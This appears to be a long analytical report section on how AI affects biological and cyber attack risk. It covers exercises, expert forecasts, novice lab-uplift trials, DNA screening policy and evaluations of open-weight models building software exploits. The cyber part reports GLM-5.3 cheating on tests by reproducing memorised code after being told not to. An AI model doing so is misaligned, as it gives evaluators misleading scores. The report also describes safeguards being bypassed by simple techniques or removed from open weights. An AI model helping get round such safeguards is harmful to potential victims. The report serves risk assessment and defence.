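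Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and staff of Cyber Command, the American military's hacking and network-defense organisation. Participants imagined a crisis in 2027 in which an enemy state's AI launched repeated attacks, adapting to each defense. Brandon Pugh, an Army adviser, suggested afterwards that the right amount of human involvement might differ between war and peace. That question also matters to a hospital, because a defender who waits for a person to approve every response may be too slow to stop an automated attack.

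### Ten pandemics out of ten

In these scripts, the damage begins before the players make their first decision. All ten runs of RAND's virus scenario included a pandemic because it was written into the script, so they are not evidence of how likely a pandemic is. The exercises also cannot show whether a group like KILL-9 would have given up after six months of failed experiments.

The designers also choose the scale of the disaster. NTI's 60 million deaths came from a model that two people at the consulting firm Deloitte developed for the exercise, not from the players' decisions, and the figure depends heavily on when the vaccine arrives. Reported cases rise from about 55,000 in mid-July to 363,000 four weeks later, doubling roughly every ten days. At that pace there would be about 47 million cases a hundred days after mid-July, compared with 857 million when the vaccine arrives in the script.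 A vaccine on day 100 wouldn't stop the disease immediately, because billions of doses would still have to be made and delivered. Still, the choice to have the vaccine take thirteen months probably accounts for most of the deaths. With a much faster vaccine, the same attack would look more like a defensive-diffusion scenario.

The choice of attackers also limits what these exercises show. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that AI risk assessors too often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. KILL-9 scores high on most of these, and the anarchists in the 2024 exercise had scientists and a stolen supply of materials. Vulnerable-world scenarios about mass access mostly concern people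 with far less. Both scripts therefore show what AI might add to a capable group, which is a reason to control the strongest design tools, but not what happens when millions of unskilled people get a chatbot.

The players in NTI's exercise judged its scenario plausible, and none favoured waiting to see how the risk developed. Their judgment carries some weight because several of them knew the subject well. But the organisers had picked them, and they had just discussed a pandemic in vivid detail, which Tversky and Kahneman found leads people to overestimate how likely an event is. Several players described the scenario as the kind of event that people assume is improbable but still want to prevent. Similarly, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank ran with its government in 2025, urges governments to act on the most challenging scenarios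 partly because they are increasingly plausible, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the exercise.

Exercises are better evidence about the people who respond. The European officials debated whether they faced a crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold for one. They also couldn't decide which systems to protect first, because their agencies hadn't assessed which were most exposed. A government can fix both problems cheaply, and doing so would also help in an ordinary cyberattack. Real ministers might do better than the players because they would have more staff, but they would also be more tired and frightened.

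Organisers who repeat a scenario could learn more by changing one fact between runs. For example, half the groups could face the open-weight model after critical services had used a similar one for two months, while the other half faced it with no warning. Comparing the groups would show whether officials would use a head start, but not how many flaws the services would have fixed.

### A risk of 0.3 percent a year

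The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It published the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), where LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The survey included a question about how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent.

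The institute then asked how the risk would change if AI reached various capabilities. The median forecast rose to 1.5 percent for several of them, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. A constant risk of 0.3 percent a year would add up to about 3 percent over a decade, and 1.5 percent a year to about 14 percent.

These forecasts concern a much smaller disaster than the exercises do. The pandemic in NTI's exercise killed 600 times the survey's minimum death toll, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 12,000 times that minimum. Someone could accept the 1.5 percent forecast and still think a single group poses very little danger to civilization.

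*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an online summary, reports that the experts' estimates fell back close to the original level when they assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders together with safeguards on AI models. If mass access included open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, anyone with the weights could remove the models' safeguards. DNA suppliers could still check orders whichever model the customer used, but protection would depend more on that screening, and the estimates would probably fall less.

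### What the panels got wrong

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the team of virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by the time the institute published the study in July 2025. The experts were off by about five years on a question close to their own field. Taken literally, this result means their estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3 percent towards 1.5 percent.

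*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that the institute's researchers ran. In it, 77 people predicted the result of a trial in which beginners with and without AI tried three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The table shows the median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete all three.

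| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the beginners' success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, though, and the differences between them are statistically uncertain.

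These panels underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a person do lab work, so no simple correction, such as assuming that experts are always too relaxed, would fix both errors. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has been beating most forecasters' near-term expectations on standard tests. There is more reason to distrust a forecast that AI won't pass some test by 2030 than a forecast about what people will manage to do with it, though the evidence on what people can do with it is thin because it comes from one trial with mid-2025 models.

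Before seeing the trial results, the 77 put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, the same median as in the earlier study, even though AI had since passed the virology test. Their definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The 0.3 percent estimate doesn't fit well with the 1.5 percent. People may react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to a real one whose limits they can see. Improved safeguards may also have lowered the forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The panels also had different members, so some of the gap may be chance.

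After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The estimates also moved closer together. That may reflect the new evidence, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which may have drawn their estimates together without making them more accurate.

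If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold difference in success would only roughly double the estimate. One reason may be that the question covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and helping beginners does little to change the chance that a virus escapes from a professional laboratory. Because the question includes accidents, the forecasters' estimate for misuse alone must be lower than the headline figure.

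The forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 percent, a little below the rest, but they disagreed almost as widely.

A year without such an outbreak in 2028 would be only weak evidence about which estimate is right, because the chance of one is 99.7 percent if the risk is 0.3 percent and 98.5 percent if it is 1.5 percent. It would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. It therefore helps to ask forecasters about the laboratory trial as well, since its result arrives within months. The trial is an imperfect substitute, because skill at predicting how beginners handle cells may not carry over to predicting how terrorists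 choose weapons.

### A poll about hacking

Experts have mostly said whether AI will favour offence or defence in cyberattacks, without giving probabilities. Zhang cites polling by Potter and colleagues (2025) as early evidence of a growing consensus that AI may favour offence, at least in the short term. A single poll can't show that agreement is growing, only that many experts agree. The poll is consistent with Buterin's admission that he is more optimistic than most people in cybersecurity.

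The words "in the short term" are compatible with both families of scenarios. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that better tools on both sides help attackers at first and defenders later, so someone who expects defenders to win in the end could still agree with the majority in the poll. The important questions are how long attackers keep the advantage and how much damage they do in that time. In a more useful survey, experts would forecast, for example, what share of serious flaws in widely used software criminals will exploit in 2028 before most users have installed a fix. Security companies already collect data of this kind, and there are thousands of flaws a year to count, so the experts would soon learn how accurate their forecasts were.

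## Experiments on whether AI helps novices with biology

The trial that surprised the forecasters is the best evidence on the first of the six assumptions, how much scarce skill AI replaces. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Using harmless materials, they tried five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

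A random half of the participants, 77 people, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 other participants (6.6 percent). If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, with rates as low as the actual ones, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result is therefore not good evidence that AI made no difference.

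There are signs that AI made a small difference. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI users succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended regularly. But Hong and colleagues compared four tasks, which gives nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one such result by luck. Perhaps stronger evidence is that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI users than of the others reached the step. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users trusted their models less as the weeks went by.

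The trial was easier than a real attack in that the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stockroom, but harder in that they couldn't study at home or ask anybody for help.

### What the uncertainty allows

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is less trustworthy than one planned in advance.

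The table applies the interval to two cases. In the first, a tenth of beginners can do a task with the internet alone. The second is the earlier example of 1,000 attackers who each have a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster. This case assumes that the uplift on one laboratory task carries over to a whole attack.

| Uplift | Beginners who complete the task | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds |
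|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (AI does harm) | 7% | 7% |
| 1 (no effect) | 10% | 10% |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 14% | 13% |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 26% | 23% |

A vulnerable-world scenario usually needs a larger effect than this. In the earlier example, AI made an unlikely disaster likely by multiplying each attacker's chance of success by ten. The trial's results make a tenfold effect on a laboratory task very unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

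The table could understate the risk in two ways. First, gains might multiply over the steps of an attack, so that a 1.42-fold gain at each of three steps would become a 2.9-fold gain overall. However, the same analysis estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, probably because a beginner who can manage the hardest task can usually manage the others. Second, AI might increase the number of attackers. The AI users in the trial began more of the tasks than the other participants did, and if AI doubled the number of people who tried to cause a disaster, the 13 percent in the table would become about 25 percent.

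### Better models, and no new laboratory trial

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the AI users' conversations and notebooks. They found that 29 people had correctly completed a computer-only part of one task, not 56 as originally counted. Twelve people went on to finish the task, which is 41 percent of those who could have succeeded, rather than 21 percent. The lower figure had made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

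The 41 percent is probably too high, because people who made the right choices at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the models were often wrong, and this was the only task that the internet-only group finished slightly more often than the group with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes identified in their study and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

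The existing studies evaluate written plans. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, teams played attackers and wrote plans with or without an AI model, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic among seven leading developers had reported a trial with human participants by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans.

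Anthropic ran another trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the results, reports that no participant produced a plan that was both much better because of the model and realistic to carry out. The model tended to suggest elaborate approaches over practical ones. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial for the company's first open-weight model. The trial compared two models, with 20 participants who wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and found no statistically significant difference. With so few participants, it could have detected only a very large difference. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

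### Test scores and company verdicts

AI does much better on computer-based biology tasks than on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents without human partners on three tasks that combine biology and software, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three.

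Part of the gap arises because experts write most test questions, in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. But the 4.16 figure also comes from beginners, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the physical work, and perhaps from newer models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

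Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need. But he notes that people built and stocked AutoDNA and intervened when equipment failed, and that its makers did not test it with beginners.

Developers have to judge a model's risk before anyone has run a trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could give a well-resourced team extremely specialised expertise that the team would otherwise lack. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also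 concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, the September model that MCNAIR reviewed, had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic treats CB-1 as crossed partly as a precaution. This doesn't mean it has watched beginners succeed with the model's help, so it doesn't contradict the trial. For CB-2, *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the company's June 2026 safety documentation, calls the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold's description used to mention helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version sounds harder to meet, so verdicts of "not crossed" under the old and new wording may not mean the same thing.

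### Why trained users are a separate worry

The same June document concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with a trial in which beginners gained little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

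Suppose 10,000 beginners each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and 20 trained people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 from the beginners and 0.02 from the trained people, or 0.03 in all. If AI does nothing for the beginners and doubles the chances of the trained people, the total rises by two thirds, to 0.05, but even a perfect trial of beginners would find no effect.

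Trained people are easier for governments and companies to deal with in one respect, since there are fewer of them and they often work for institutions that know who they are. But they are the users defenders least want to cut off, because they include the people who make vaccines.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the beginners who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to require a teacher. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though every supply they needed was in the next room.

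### Checking orders for DNA

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path. Her team found that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models was cheap and easy. She therefore wants obstacles along the whole path: limits on dangerous information, control of materials, early detection, and a fast response that also identifies the attacker.

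Controlling materials mostly means screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the screening software has to improve as AI does. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that some screening programs missed sequences they should have flagged. The programs' makers fixed most of the problem, but the fix protected only the suppliers who installed it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software instead of relying on suppliers' claims. New machines must block any job the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can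 lose federal funding for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt from this policy. In NTI's exercise, the fictional group KILL-9 posed as a start-up to buy its DNA, and a start-up without federal grants could do the same under these rules. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports further objections. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules leave out the many DNA printers already in laboratories, and that screening doesn't close every route to a dangerous organism. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress, but isn't sure that NIST will get the money to do the work.

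Bills in both chambers of Congress could widen the coverage of screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA manufacturers signed too, which is more impressive because mandatory screening would cost AI companies almost nothing, though careful manufacturers would gain if their careless rivals also had to pay for screening. Coverage could also widen abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers.

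The policy will take 29 months to go from the president's order in May 2025 to full effect in October 2027, while capabilities have been reaching open-weight models in six to twelve months.

### Vaccines, detection and filters

Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. That December, regulators authorised the first vaccines to pass large trials. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of those eleven months, so an AI model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week. AI could save more time by helping to plan trials or run factories, but trial participants would still have to receive the doses and wait to see whether they fall ill.

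If cases double every ten days, as in NTI's scenario, one case becomes about 1,000 in 100 days. In 330 days, roughly the time the Covid vaccines took, it becomes 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people stay at home or become immune, but the calculation shows why CEPI wants vaccines in 100 days.

The hundred days for developing a vaccine begin only when somebody notices the disease. If that happens on day 60, the vaccine is ready on day 160, when there are about 65,000 cases. Noticing it on day 30 would cut that number to about 8,000. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 infections instead of one is already 100 days ahead, which is one reason a deliberate release could be worse than a natural epidemic. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab that will begin with earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments,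 using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

Air filters already installed in a building work against an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. If a city has 10,000 classrooms and enough electricians to equip 25 each working day, the job takes 400 working days, or more than a year and a half. If an AI model designs a filter at half the price, the city can afford more filters, but the electricians still need 400 days. If they start when the outbreak does, most classrooms will have no filter when a vaccine developed in 100 days is ready.

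## Tests of open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity

Attacks on software are much easier to test than attacks with a disease. Researchers can let an AI model attack a copy of a browser on an isolated machine and learn within days whether the attack works, without endangering anyone. Several groups have therefore tested how well 2026 models can hack.

### How far open models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. A model's lag is the time since a closed model first scored as high. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5,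 so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

The scores are too imprecise to show how far any single open-weight model lags behind closed ones. Epoch's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which would put it anywhere from level with the best closed models to eight months behind them. Averaging over several models helps, but the resulting estimate of four months may still be too low. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

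A general score is only a rough guide to hacking ability, and two government bodies test hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience in security. The other is a set of simulated networks. The main one is a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a model has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

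The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, gives each model a score similar to a chess rating in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The rating depends on which tasks the model solves and how hard they are, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI can use these ratings to compare models that were given different tests.

Both bodies looked for the closed model that did about as well as the open one. The lag is the time between the two releases.

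| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| British short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| British short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| British simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| American hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| American tests in all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

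AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the corporate network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at hacking at the time, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

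Open models were also cheaper. One attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help little if the model always stalls at the same step. Low prices also help defenders, including volunteers like the two who maintain the compression library.

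These lags measure the age of the closed model that an open model matched, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would do the same. On one of CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

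### GLM-5.3 draws level on one test

An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw, and building one takes several steps, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the target. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) records how far a model gets with each of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Lee and Brumley object that earlier tests counted a crash as a success, which hid where models got stuck. The model receives the flawed program and the fix, so ExploitBench measures what it can do with a flaw that somebody else has found.

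Open models' scores on this scale rose quickly. Kimi K3, which followed GLM-5.2, scored 32 percent, according to CAISI. In late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay for safety work. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit tests. Both models started from the same base model, and all the gains came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, although the company says the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected.

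This matters for judgments about releasing weights, because GLM-5.2 had been out for only about ten weeks. A developer's pre-release tests cover the model only as it is at the time, but anyone who downloads it can train it further. Few people have Z.ai's computing power or know-how, but other AI companies do.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

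Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The figures are compatible with GLM-5.3 being anywhere from 6 percentage points worse to 3 points better. Mythos Preview scored 14 percent here and 57 percent in CAISI's tests because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gave credit for partial progress.

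Attackers can try again after a failure. If every attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 72 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since some flaws are easy for a model and others are beyond it. In Lee and Brumley's own results, as summarised by Anthropic, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to fully exploit any managed two, and only with proprietary software built around it. On a harder private test of Anthropic's, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none.

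Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see an open rival as dangerous. Its account of the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also presents the restricted release of Mythos Preview as the responsible alternative. But CAISI doesn't sell models, and its four-month estimate fits the time between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI may have its own bias because it is part of a government competing with China, though it had reported that GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks better than other Chinese models.

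In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked on Claude. This comparison is less useful because anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals directly, as Anthropic's researchers did with little damage to the model's other abilities. Refusals also don't help much when a request looks legitimate. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, which are also part of a security researcher's job.

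Four months is about 120 days, slightly more than the 110 that defenders needed in the earlier example. But when the times varied at random, a head start of that length protected a defender only 59 percent of the time. And only a limited group of defenders had Mythos Preview from the first day.

### Cheating in the tests

GLM-5.3 does less well on longer attacks. Irregular, a security research firm, gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, but in a different version of the test, so the comparison is approximate.

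In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Pogorelec (2026) also reports the violations in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. They are a reason for caution about scores on publicly known flaws, such as those in ExploitBench. A model that read about a flaw during training may be remembering part of the answer, in which case its score would overstate how well it handles new flaws. This could inflate closed models' scores too, so it affects absolute scores more than estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

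### Six Firefox releases

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an experiment for Epoch AI that largely avoids this problem. It used fixes from around September and October, almost certainly too recent for GLM-5.3 to have seen in training. It also tested something criminals might actually want to do.

Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix appears in the published code before it reaches the browser's 200 million users. In the past, few attackers could exploit this part of the patch gap, because working back from a fix to the flaw took a lot of time and expertise.

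To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, Ament and colleagues built a realistic offline environment and gave GLM-5.3 only information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

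The $1,000 figure excludes startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary testing and making the offline environment realistic. A real gang would have to pay some of these costs, which would deter many unsophisticated hackers. But it would pay them only once. After that, a new exploit for every weekly release would cost about $52,000 a year, which a gang that steals passwords on a large scale could afford.

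The six successes are also not independent. In the most recent versions, Firefox's other protections still blocked the attack after GLM-5.3 had exploited the public fix, and the model got past them with a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, but how much harder is unclear because all six versions they attacked came before it. The episode also slightly supports the defensive-diffusion scenario, because an open-weight model found a flaw that Mozilla could then remove for every user who updates.

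Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. If exploitable fixes become public at random times and all ship at the end of the week, attackers who need 48 hours to build an exploit can finish before the release for 71 percent of the fixes, and attackers who need 12 hours can do so for 93 percent. Daily releases would cut these shares to zero and 50 percent, not counting the time users take to install the update. Ament and colleagues also recommend that Mozilla keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would be harder for volunteers who do all their work in public.

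Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on those as well. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Kumari describes an Anthropic test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit for Chrome with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing that cost $20.40. But that model started from known flaws, so its exploit would presumably work only on browsers that had not been updated.

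Closed models can also exploit the patch gap. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. This result is at least as good as GLM-5.3's six out of six, because an attacker can choose among the many fixes in each Firefox release, and Mythos Preview had the harder goal of running its own code on the victim's computer. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. So keeping code secret may not protect a company for long once open models can do the same.

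### An exploit that open models could not adapt

The security firm Hacktron got a different result in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. Frontier models adapted an existing exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed.

The difference from the Firefox result may be partly due to the targets. Millions of people run the same few versions of Firefox, so one exploit can work against many of them. PHP servers differ in their version, their extensions and the website they run, so an exploit built for one rarely works on another. An attacker therefore needs either a lot of skill or a model that can repeatedly adapt the exploit. This gives small websites some protection from people who only have open models, but it also gives criminals a reason to buy stolen access to closed models from services like Jet Night. Hacktron expects the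 gap between open and frontier models to narrow.

### Targets, delivery, detection and motive

Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker with a working exploit must still find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but argues that building exploits has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, doubts that any one task holds back most of the criminal economy, because attackers can already buy access and weapons from specialists. Saxe worries more about AI agents that help with many tasks at once, on machines that no developer can monitor.

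Suppose an attack campaign takes 100 days. If building the exploit takes 60 of those days and AI cuts that to two, the campaign takes 42 days and a gang can run more than twice as many. If building the exploit takes only 10 days, cutting that to two saves eight days and changes little. ExploitBench tests only exploit building, so its results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

The Firefox experiment did not test whether an attacker could get a victim to visit the web page. A real attacker has to lure people there, perhaps by sending emails or breaking into a popular website. If 10,000 people came, the computing would cost ten cents a visitor, but the more people visit, the sooner somebody is likely to notice the page and block it.

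AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that makes hundreds of clumsy attempts could do well there but be detected in a hospital with a good security team. However, many hospitals have nobody monitoring their networks at night, so the tests may be fairly realistic for the weakest targets.

A model in a test attacks because a researcher told it to, but the number of real attacks depends on who wants to carry them out and what they expect to gain. The Firefox exploit would suit the many ordinary thieves, because stolen passwords are worth money. It would be much less useful to someone who wants to kill people.

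Most of these tests also give the model only to the attacker. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense. They could learn more by repeating the experiment after a second team had used GLM-5.3 to search each Firefox version for a week and Mozilla had repaired what the team found. The number of exploits that still worked would show how much defenders gain from having the same model.

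## What attackers have done since strong open-weight models appeared

A real attacker also has to find victims, reach them and stay unnoticed, which the tests left out. If vulnerable-world scenarios are right about software, some attackers should by now be using downloaded models to do far more damage than criminals did before.

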